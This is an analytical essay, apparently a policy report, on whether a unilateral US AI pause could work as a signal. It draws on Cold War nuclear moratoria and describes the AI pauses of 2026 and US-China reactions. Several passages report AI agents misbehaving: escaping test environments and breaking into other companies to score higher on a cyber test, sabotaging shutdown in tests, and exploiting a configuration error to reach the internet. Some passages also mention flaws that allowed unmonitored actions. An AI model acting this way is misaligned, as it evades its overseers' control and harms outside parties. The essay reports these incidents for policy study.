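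Irreversibility therefore fits the three outcomes better than cost does. But none of these moves was both expensive and irreversible throughout, so we cannot use them to test the advice as a whole.

An irreversible step might work even when it reveals little about the mover's aims, plausibly because it limits the harm an insincere mover can do. A mover that has destroyed its weapons cannot quickly replace them, so the rival needs less trust to match the step.

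This is less convincing because Moscow responded to the American steps of 1969 and 1991 when the United States had only promised to destroy the weapons. Moscow may have believed the promise because it knew the Americans had little use for the weapons. If so, the small sacrifice made the promise easier to believe.

Irreversible steps also tend to involve little sacrifice, because governments are most willing to destroy weapons they no longer want. Bush destroyed the nuclear artillery shells but only stored the naval Tomahawks, which the Pentagon still valued. A government that follows the advice to take irreversible steps will therefore probably choose ones that sacrifice little, despite the advice to give up something it values.

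Bidgood and Revill's other advice is less demanding. They recommend building on recent agreements, as Bush did two months after signing START. They also want the state that moves first to say clearly what a measure covers and to show that it has carried the measure out, whether or not the rival believes it. The dispute over what Gorbachev meant by "central storage" supports the advice on clarity, and the doubts about Russian compliance in the 1990s support the advice on proof.

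### How people interpret a costly gesture

In an experiment, researchers can show the same gesture to people with different views, which they cannot do with historical cases. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The costly signals drove opinions further apart. Those who most needed reassurance were the least likely to change their minds, because people tended to accept information that suited their existing outlook and dismiss the rest.

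Applying Bayes' rule to invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a dove and a hawk in the rival state both think a sincere state would halt with probability 0.6. The dove thinks the mover is sincere with probability 0.5 and that an exploitative state would halt with probability 0.1. The hawk puts these probabilities at 0.2 and 0.5. After the halt, the dove's belief that the mover is sincere rises to 0.86, while the hawk's rises to only 0.23, so the gap between them more than doubles. If matching requires a belief above two-thirds, the rival matches the halt only if the dove is in office.

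This resembles 1985, when the halt apparently impressed the American public and a few officials but not Reagan's inner circle. It also fits 1991, when Gorbachev needed little reassurance but the doubters in Moscow still had to be persuaded. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a state has to know something about the outlook of the people it is trying to convince.

People may also be quicker to see hostility than goodwill. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public. Respondents saw mobilising even a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. If officials react the same way, ending a moratorium may do more harm than the moratorium did good. American memories of Khrushchev's test halt are consistent with this.

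Both studies surveyed Americans, few of whom will ever have to respond to a foreign government. This may be a minor limitation, because a large body of survey research suggests that elites and the public respond to such experiments in similar ways. A bigger limitation is that the studies examined what people believed about another state, and a government can match a step without believing that the other state means well. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory games come closer to a real decision because the players chose whether to cooperate, and in those games low trust hindered reassurance.

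### Reciprocity over four decades

The historical statistics give more reason for hope. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman studied how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another from 1948 to 1989. They found that the three countries did reciprocate, and that relations had improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". They point out that game theorists, psychologists and quantitative researchers had all recommended cooperative initiatives followed by reciprocal responses, but that critics doubted real governments behaved this way.

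Governments acted out of bureaucratic routine as well as reciprocity. The three relationships also influenced one another asymmetrically. In 1969, for example, the Soviet Union's quarrel with China made it more interested in an agreement, which an analyst who looked only at Washington and Moscow could miss.

The American refusal to stop testing in 1985 is consistent with these results, since a tendency over four decades can include many individual failures. A leader cannot use that tendency to know whether a rival will match a particular halt. The data also end before the 1991 exchange and the satellite pledge.

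But the uneven pattern suggests that it is a mistake to judge a move too soon. Bidgood and Revill likewise find that responses are often delayed and rarely linear. As of October 2026, the satellite pledge is about four and a half years old. In early 1990, about as long after Gorbachev halted Soviet tests, the United States had not halted its own either.

### Too few cases for so many causes

Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and three cases can cover at most three of them. The two extra cases help a little, but the causes tend to occur together. As the Cold War ended, the two governments trusted each other more, finished most of their build-ups and had less use for tactical weapons. Any of these changes could explain why the 1991 cuts were matched. Bidgood and Revill, who compared only three American and Soviet cases, call their findings hypotheses.

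Comparisons within a case hold more things constant than comparisons between cases, so the refusal to scrap the multiple-warhead missiles is stronger evidence for self-interest than anything in the table. It is still limited evidence, because it comes from a single refusal by one government in one week.

The moves are also well known partly because something came of them, or because a famous leader made them. Historians are less likely to study a halt that the rival ignored and the mover dropped, so the rate of success may be lower than these cases suggest. Quiet successes can go unnoticed too. Rabia Akhtar, for example, thinks India's and Pakistan's long restraint on nuclear testing is valuable because it buys time and makes a rival more predictable. A fairer test would start with every halt states have announced, including those no rival answered.

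## What a unilateral AI pause would give up, and what a rival could check

A unilateral AI pause is a halt by one state, or by companies under its law, to training or deploying its most capable AI systems. Most of the debate concerns the United States, whose companies have the most capable models, and China, whose companies come next. How much the pausing side would give up, and how much of the pause its rival could see, depends on which activities stop.

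### Training, deployment and automated research

A government that stops its companies from training more capable models loses nothing on the first day, because the existing models keep working and earning money. The loss begins when the next model would have been ready and grows each month, as it did for the Soviet weapons laboratories. The companies can recover part of it by using the pause to improve their methods and build data centres, so that they train faster afterwards, but they cannot recover the value their chips lose while idle or undo the rival's progress.

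A halt to deployment costs money at once, because customers lose the models they were paying for. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, points to a US order of June 2026 that made the AI company Anthropic suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone. This kind of halt is also the easiest to undo, since the company can put the trained model back online, although some customers may have moved to a competitor. But it does little to slow research, and a suspicious rival would point out that the company can keep improving its models in private.

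A state could also forbid its companies to use AI for AI research. Patell and Guest note that AI systems already help to develop their successors. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), gives the example of models that write efficient low-level code for AI chips, which makes experiments faster and cheaper. Without this help, research would slow immediately, and the loss would compound because better models would have helped to build even better ones. Companies could switch the tools back on in a day but would not recover the missed progress. This halt is also the hardest to define, because the same assistant can fix a company's website and write its training code.

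Stopping only one of these activities may shift effort to the others. A company barred from training a larger model can use the idle chips to run more automated research on its existing models.

### How far ahead the United States is

If the leader is L months ahead and pauses for p months while the rival keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to L − p months. A leader four months ahead that pauses for six months ends up two months behind.

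The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates L by calculating one overall ability score for each model from its test results, then finding the date when American models had reached the same level. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own figures implied two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it fixed its set of tests in advance and kept some of them private.

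The American lead looked shorter by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February at cyber tasks. Those lags of about six and four months are shorter than the seven-month average that Epoch AI, a research organisation, found for Chinese models from 2023 to December 2025. The lag in that period ranged from four to 14 months.

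Then the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. It beat the best public American models in one set of coding tests and challenged the usual estimates that American models lead by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But scaling01 put it about five months behind on Epoch AI's broad index, using a preliminary score, and only about a month and a half behind on a commercial index that gives more weight to coding and office-style tasks. It performed significantly below the newest American models on cyber tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

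| Estimate | What it compares | US lead (months) | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 | 2 ahead |
| Epoch AI | Average, 2023–25 | 7 | 1 ahead |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 | Level |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, broad index | 5 | 1 behind |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4 | 2 behind |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, commercial index | 1.5 | 4.5 behind |

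Six months is probably the best single figure for overall ability. Western experts generally give the same figure, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), published in the New York Times in September. Some published figures are not in months. *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Stanford report that the top American model led by 2.7 per cent on a popular ranking in March. Using that percentage in the formula requires knowing how fast scores on the ranking rise.

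Another common measure is the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones, which stay on the developer's servers. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. For cyber tasks alone, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. These figures resemble the US–China gap because the leading open models are Chinese. But China's Alibaba has kept some of its models closed, and OpenAI has released open ones. If an American company published its best model tomorrow, the gap between open and closed models would vanish, but the American lead would look the same until Chinese companies had learned from the release.

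All these estimates rely on release dates, which may understate the lead. Anthropic gave its employees access to a version of its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. The estimates also measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level, but a government considering a pause needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level.

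Using the trends of individual Chinese companies, scaling01 projects that they will match Mythos Preview 6.6 to 12.5 months after its April launch, with central estimates just under nine months. More than three of those months had passed when scaling01 made the projection in July. If the United States had stopped then with nothing better than Mythos Preview, its lead would have lasted a little over five more months on the central estimates.

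### If the rival copies, or progress compounds

The remaining lead is L − p only if the rival's pace stays the same. If the rival instead makes r months of progress in each month of the pause, the remaining lead is L − rp.

A pause could lower r, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models. One method is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such efforts to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gain from distillation.

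Suppose copying accounts for 40 per cent of the rival's progress. The leader is four months ahead and stops training for six months, but keeps its models on sale. The rival catches up after four months. With nothing left to copy, it then slows to 0.6 of its earlier pace and ends the pause 1.2 months ahead, instead of the two months it would have gained at full pace. If the leader also withdraws its models on the first day, the rival makes only 3.6 months of progress during the pause, and the leader keeps a lead of 0.4 months. Halting deployment therefore helps protect the lead while training is stopped. In practice it would protect less, because the rival can keep any answers it has already collected.

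The pause could also raise r if customers, investors and researchers moved to the rival. With r at 1.25, the same leader would end up 3.5 months behind. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming for human-level general AI. If he is right, the Chinese government may not rush to exploit an American pause, though Moonshot and Z.ai might.

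As long as both sides follow the same upward curve, compounding doesn't change L − p, the lead left after a pause, but it makes each month matter more. The length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead has AI that can complete tasks twice as long as its rival's AI can. If the leader pauses for six months and falls two months behind, the tasks its AI can complete will be about 30 per cent shorter than the rival's. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, the same two-month deficit would make them half as long as the rival's.

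The leader may catch up after the pause. If it resumes at 1.25 times the rival's pace, it makes up a two-month deficit in eight months. The American advantage in chips makes a faster pace plausible, but only if the pause has not also stopped data centre construction.

### What a rival could see

A government can test the models a rival's companies release. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's model, ran it on servers it controlled and found it weaker than DeepSeek's figures suggested. A government can learn much less when a company releases nothing, because the company may have stopped training or may be training in secret.

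Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction, and its power supply is hard to conceal. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, so a data centre that draws full power during a pause may still be complying with it.

Chip purchases can be traced only in part. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. It also cites Singapore's fraud charges against three men over the alleged true destination of AI servers. Documents can therefore reveal a buyer, but buyers can also rent chips abroad or disguise where the chips are going.

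| Activity | What outsiders can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Seismic waves, within minutes | Very small or muffled tests |
| Destroying a satellite | A cloud of fragments | Whether it was a "test" |
| Releasing a model | What the model can do | How long the developer has had it |
| Building a data centre | Buildings and power supply | What the chips compute |
| Buying chips | Some tenders and shipments | Rented or smuggled chips |
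| Training a model | Little until its release | Size, purpose and result |
| Using AI for research in-house | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Other countries could detect the Soviet nuclear tests when Khrushchev resumed them in 1961, but a state that secretly resumed AI training might continue for months before its rival noticed. In the signalling model, this delay makes an announced AI pause weak evidence of sincerity.

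An American pause would be easier to check if Congress wrote it into law. The law would be public, and thousands of employees would know whether their company was obeying it. Dodge and Hochberg oppose agreements with Beijing, arguing that the United States keeps its treaties because its legal system enforces them, while China's rulers can ignore theirs. If Chinese officials also see this difference, they have more reason to believe in an American pause written into law than Washington would have to believe in a Chinese one.

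### Verifying limits on AI computing

Nuclear verification relies on physical measurement. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with AI, where researchers have no comparable instrument for detecting a dangerous model before it does harm. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough for experts from both sides to accept the result.

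Patell and Guest argue that a rival would have to believe both that the systems it knows about lack certain abilities, or would refuse to use them, and that there are no capable systems it doesn't know about. Checking the first claim is hard partly because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo training that made it refuse requests. Checking the second might require inspectors to track large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres.

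A training pause mostly needs the second kind of check, because the rival only has to know that nobody is training a bigger model, not how a model would behave. That makes computing power the most promising thing to verify. Dodge and Hochberg say that neither chip time nor model weights are "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They are probably right about weights, which fit on a few drives, but they go too far about chips, because training a leading model takes large numbers of chips, which need buildings and electricity. Inspectors who knew where most of the chips were would still have to find out what they were being used for, without learning the company's secrets.

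Engineers have proposed building the checks into the chips, so that the hardware would enforce a limit. Patell and Guest report that this technology may still need "several years" of development, so a pause in the near future would have to do without it. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which governments tell each other more about their military AI without agreeing to any limits. Such exchanges can fade, as the progress reports on the 1991 nuclear cuts did.

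### Arguments over pausing alone

Patell and Guest argue for restraint without a pause. They fear that China or Russia may come to believe that American AI threatens their survival, and may attack to remove the threat even at the risk of nuclear war. They propose that the United States commit not to use AI to threaten those countries' survival, however capable its AI becomes. Rivals would not need to trust this commitment completely. A rival that already doubts that AI could make the United States so dominant needs only enough reassurance to decide against a war.

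Their analysis suggests that a pause would work poorly as a signal. They argue that an aggressive America would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, because it could dominate everyone later. It would therefore accept almost any fixed loss to look harmless, and a pause is largely a loss of this kind. They see more promise in arrangements that penalize a broken promise, such as assets held by a third party that the United States would forfeit. But a pause also delays the capability that the rival fears, an advantage they do not discuss. It can therefore lower the risk of attack even if the rival thinks the worst of American intentions, provided that the rival can see the pause is real.

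Dodge and Hochberg reject restraint altogether. They argue that China, because it is behind, would gain from slowing everyone else down while secretly speeding up. They also consider AI unsuited to limits because it is a general-purpose technology, and the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They think the United States should instead deny China chips and manufacturing tools and go "as quickly as possible".

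Their warning about cheating applies to treaties, since a rival that has promised nothing cannot cheat. Their point about China's position matters more for a lone pause, because every month of it would help the side that is behind. But they cite estimates that Western control over key inputs could last five to ten years. If so, a pause of a few months would leave the main American advantage intact, and speed matters less than they say. They also cite a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow shutdown, and in seven of 100 when they had. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage.) They accept that such behaviour matters, but do not explain how going faster would deal with it.

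Other writers see this danger as the reason to stop. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that escaped control would threaten its maker as well, whereas the atomic bomb threatened its target. A state might therefore pause purely for its own sake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

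*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the argument as a game between a leader and a laggard. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how bad each side thinks a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains and how sure both sides are that superintelligence is possible. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. In between, each may be willing to pause only if the other does. In some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the leader expects to win anyway and the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

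A simpler calculation shows why the size of the lead matters so much. Count a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 0 and a catastrophe as −C. Let w be the leader's chance of winning if both race, and v its chance of still winning, safely, if it pauses alone. The rival keeps racing and, if it wins, runs the same 15 per cent risk. Pausing alone is then the better choice when

C > (0.85w − v) / 0.15v

With a large lead, w might be 0.9 and v 0.6, and the leader should pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be about twice as bad as winning would be good. With a small lead, w might be 0.55 and v 0.1, and the catastrophe would have to be about 25 times as bad as winning would be good. If pausing guarantees that the rival wins, v is zero and no value of C is high enough to justify a pause, because the rival runs the same risk anyway.

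The weak point in the case for pausing alone is that loss of control threatens everyone, so a state does not escape it by leaving the race to others. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper argues that governments' fear of AI is growing, but does not claim that it is already strong enough to make them stop. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk.

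Some people who take the danger just as seriously support only coordinated pauses. They see a lead as time the leader can use for safety work when its systems become dangerous. A leader that is six months ahead and pauses for four months now will have only two left when it may need them most. They also argue that nuclear cuts are a poor guide to AI pauses, because a country that gives up some warheads can still deter an attack with the rest, while a country that gives up its lead has no similar reserve.

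Supporters of pausing alone can reply that the rival may slow down too, because it has less to copy or feels less pressure. The example with 40 per cent copying suggests that this slowdown would probably save only part of the lead. A stronger reply is that a coordinated pause may never come. A coordinated pause needs verification more than a lone pause does, since each side stops only because it believes the other has. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article argues that even a narrow, conditional agreement is unworkable for this reason. Amir would rather start with rules that help a state whether or not its rivals follow them, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

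### Which conditions from history hold for AI

AI development has not levelled off, which is the clearest difference from 1991, when both build-ups were nearly finished. At the current rate of doubling, a state that paused for six months would give up an almost threefold increase in the length of task a model can handle. A joint freeze would also be awkward, because it would keep the Chinese companies in second place just as they were closing the gap.

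Rapid progress is also a reason not to wait for a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that the technology may have moved on before negotiators finish. Bush had a similar reason for acting without a treaty in 1991, but his commanders were glad to give up many of the weapons, and no AI company is known to want to give up its best model.

Irreversible steps are also harder to find. The United States could destroy an artillery shell and show the pieces, but a company that deletes a model may have kept a copy, and its researchers still know how they built it. The nearest equivalent to destroying warheads would be scrapping chips, which no government is likely to do. Bush could also order his own forces to stand down, but private companies own the leading AI models, and a president would need a law or the companies' consent to stop them.

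The condition most likely to hold is that the rival has its own interest in stopping. An AI system that escaped control in California would endanger China too, just as stray warheads threatened more than one country in 1991 and orbital debris does today. But Soviet commanders were already bringing their warheads home before Bush made his offer, whereas Chinese companies are still training larger models.

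The two countries' nuclear weapons may also make it safer to fall behind for a while. Patell and Guest doubt that even very powerful AI would let one state dominate another that can retaliate. If they are right, the winner of the race would gain less than many people assume. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller prize makes it easier for both sides to stop.

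## How Washington and Beijing have read the AI pauses of 2026

By early December 2026, no government appears to have declared a unilateral AI pause. The closest was a US order in June that made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, but it covered only one company. OpenAI and Anthropic have also halted parts of their own work, and there have been several proposals for everyone to slow down. Official responses to these events show how Washington and Beijing talk about restraint, but they are only weak evidence of what either government would do if the other stopped.

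### What the companies stopped

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach at one of those companies, Hugging Face, had forced OpenAI to pause training.

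On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause affected work to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*).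 Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Anthropic had a similar problem. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the company had misconfigured the tests. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments.

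| Step | Date in 2026 | What stopped | How long | Over? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause | 4 June | Nothing | – | – | To influence others |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Yes | Response to the Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic's halts | Announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear for the evaluations | Probably a response to its own breaches |
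| Amodei's slowdown proposal | 12 September | Nothing | – | – | To influence others |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October | Response to an escape |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | One model's public release | No end date given | Unclear | Response to internal tests |

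The companies stopped work to fix faults, much as an airline grounds its aircraft, and none of these halts appears to have depended on what competitors did. The companies also lost little by stopping. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, an 11-day delay leaves a company about 6 per cent behind where it would have been on that measure. OpenAI also used the time for security work it needed to do anyway.

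Outsiders could not easily follow even these short pauses. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks a foreign government relying on the company's public statements could have believed the pause was still on. In a pilot review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Chinese officials would have had far less access than either group.

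### Proposals to slow down

In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let the leading laboratories slow down or pause together. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent safety evaluators work inside AI companies, that the leading developers coordinate on safety, and that governments cooperate more closely. According to NDTV Profit, he said he wanted to keep development at a manageable pace rather than halt it.

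Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what anyone else did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). This is the closest anyone came in 2026 to a reciprocal unilateral measure. It was easy to match because evaluators do not by themselves slow a company down, and the two companies have much less to fear from each other than two nuclear powers do.

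Neither company offered to stop alone, and Anthropic had already withdrawn a promise that might have required it to. Its safety policy used to commit it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the reason in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

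Anthropic argued in its June report that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors and do much less for safety than a joint pause would, according to the summary in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The petition's signatories also wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down.

The February change suggests that such promises bind a company only weakly. Anthropic had made its promise publicly, yet three months after withdrawing it, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. A Chinese official could reasonably consider this when judging how long an American company would keep a promise to pause.

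### The American government's position

Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Amodei proposed one. Later that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which his administration calls superintelligence, or SI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him telling the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that "we have to watch it".

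A company's pause is therefore almost no evidence of the American government's aims. OpenAI would probably have stopped training after its models escaped, whatever those aims were, so the pause should not have changed a Chinese official's view of them.

Washington could have made the pauses more informative by endorsing them, asking other companies to join or proposing a law. Trump instead rejected a slowdown, which also gave companies reason to expect that the White House would not punish them for ending a pause early. Some members of Congress want him to support a slowdown. In late November the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency".

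Anthropic is a particularly poor guide to what the government intends. In February it refused to drop its restrictions on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign competitors. The Fudan analysis describes this dispute in detail, so at least some Chinese observers knew that Amodei did not speak for the president.

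### Beijing's replies

China's Foreign Ministry responded on the same Monday as Trump, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. It called on countries to develop the technology in an "open and inclusive" way. In the sentences NDTV Profit quotes, the ministry names no company. But The Insider, a Russian news site summarising a Washington Post report, says the ministry's spokesperson accused the heads of American AI companies of spreading narratives about threats.

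The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, was blunter, calling Amodei's proposal part of a "Cold War playbook" and the companies hypocritical and short-sighted. In its view, the companies really wanted to slow Chinese AI through technological barriers and control over the rules, keep the United States dominant, and shut China out of global AI governance.

China's minister of state security published an article that weekend in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine under the country's internet regulator. He complained that some countries use their lead in AI to restrict others' access to advanced technology while claiming to protect national security. He added that both the Biden and Trump administrations had limited exports of key chips to China. It is doubtful that the article was a direct reply to the slowdown proposal, as The Insider presents it, because Amodei published on the Saturday and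 a magazine article would normally have been written earlier. The passage The Insider quotes is about export controls and does not mention a slowdown.

Export controls were still a good reason for suspicion. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China. If both countries slowed down while only China struggled to buy chips, the American lead would probably last longer. Chinese officials could learn little about motives from this combination of a slowdown and export controls, because an American company seeking permanent dominance might have proposed it as readily as one frightened of its own models.

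The Global Times theory explains other parts of the proposal less well. Amodei described China as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI, but he also urged Washington to seek international limits with Beijing, which fits poorly with an aim of excluding China. Placing independent evaluators inside Anthropic's offices would not hold back any Chinese company.

The Fudan University analysis, published on 17 June, gives a fuller Chinese reading of Anthropic's earlier call for a pause. It is by academics who do not speak for the government. The analysis notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, three days before the call, and that a reputation for safety could raise the company's value. On 9 June Anthropic released two new models. The analysis also argues that Anthropic expressed only a vague willingness to join a pause itself.

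Their suspicion about the listing is hard to confirm, since a call to halt the company's main work could just as easily have frightened investors. Their argument about verification is stronger. In May the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks, where outsiders can see even less than in private data centres. Anthropic had cited the INF Treaty in its report as a reason to think verification was possible, but accepted that AI would be harder to check than nuclear weapons.

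Much of the Fudan criticism draws on Americans. It cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of seeking government protection from cheaper competitors, and Altman, who had earlier called the company's approach "fear-based marketing". Chinese readers could doubt Anthropic's motives without distrusting the United States as a whole, because prominent Americans were already doubting them.

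### The dialogue since September

The two governments held talks on AI despite the harsh words. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September, ten days after the Foreign Ministry's remarks, China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

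Xi Jinping was on a state visit to Washington that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua called the November session the next round, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, following the American account, called it the first.

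Neither government presented the dialogue as a step towards a pause. Bessent said future sessions might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

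VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the incident channel was still not operating and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

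On 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met again, the State Department announced a declaration on AI supply chains. The United States had signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning replied the next day that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed, exclusive" circles, as Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reported.

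Mao was answering a question about supply chains, so her remarks are not evidence of how Beijing would interpret a pause, but they do repeat the September complaint about exclusion. If the United States stopped training and asked these nine partners to join first, Beijing might well object to the group before considering the pause, much as Moscow and Beijing objected to American sponsorship of the satellite resolution.

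Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but neither government put this in writing. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Volný's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions on using nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is broader, but nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

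Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a clear change from September. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. In the same appearance, he urged American communities to accept more data centres.

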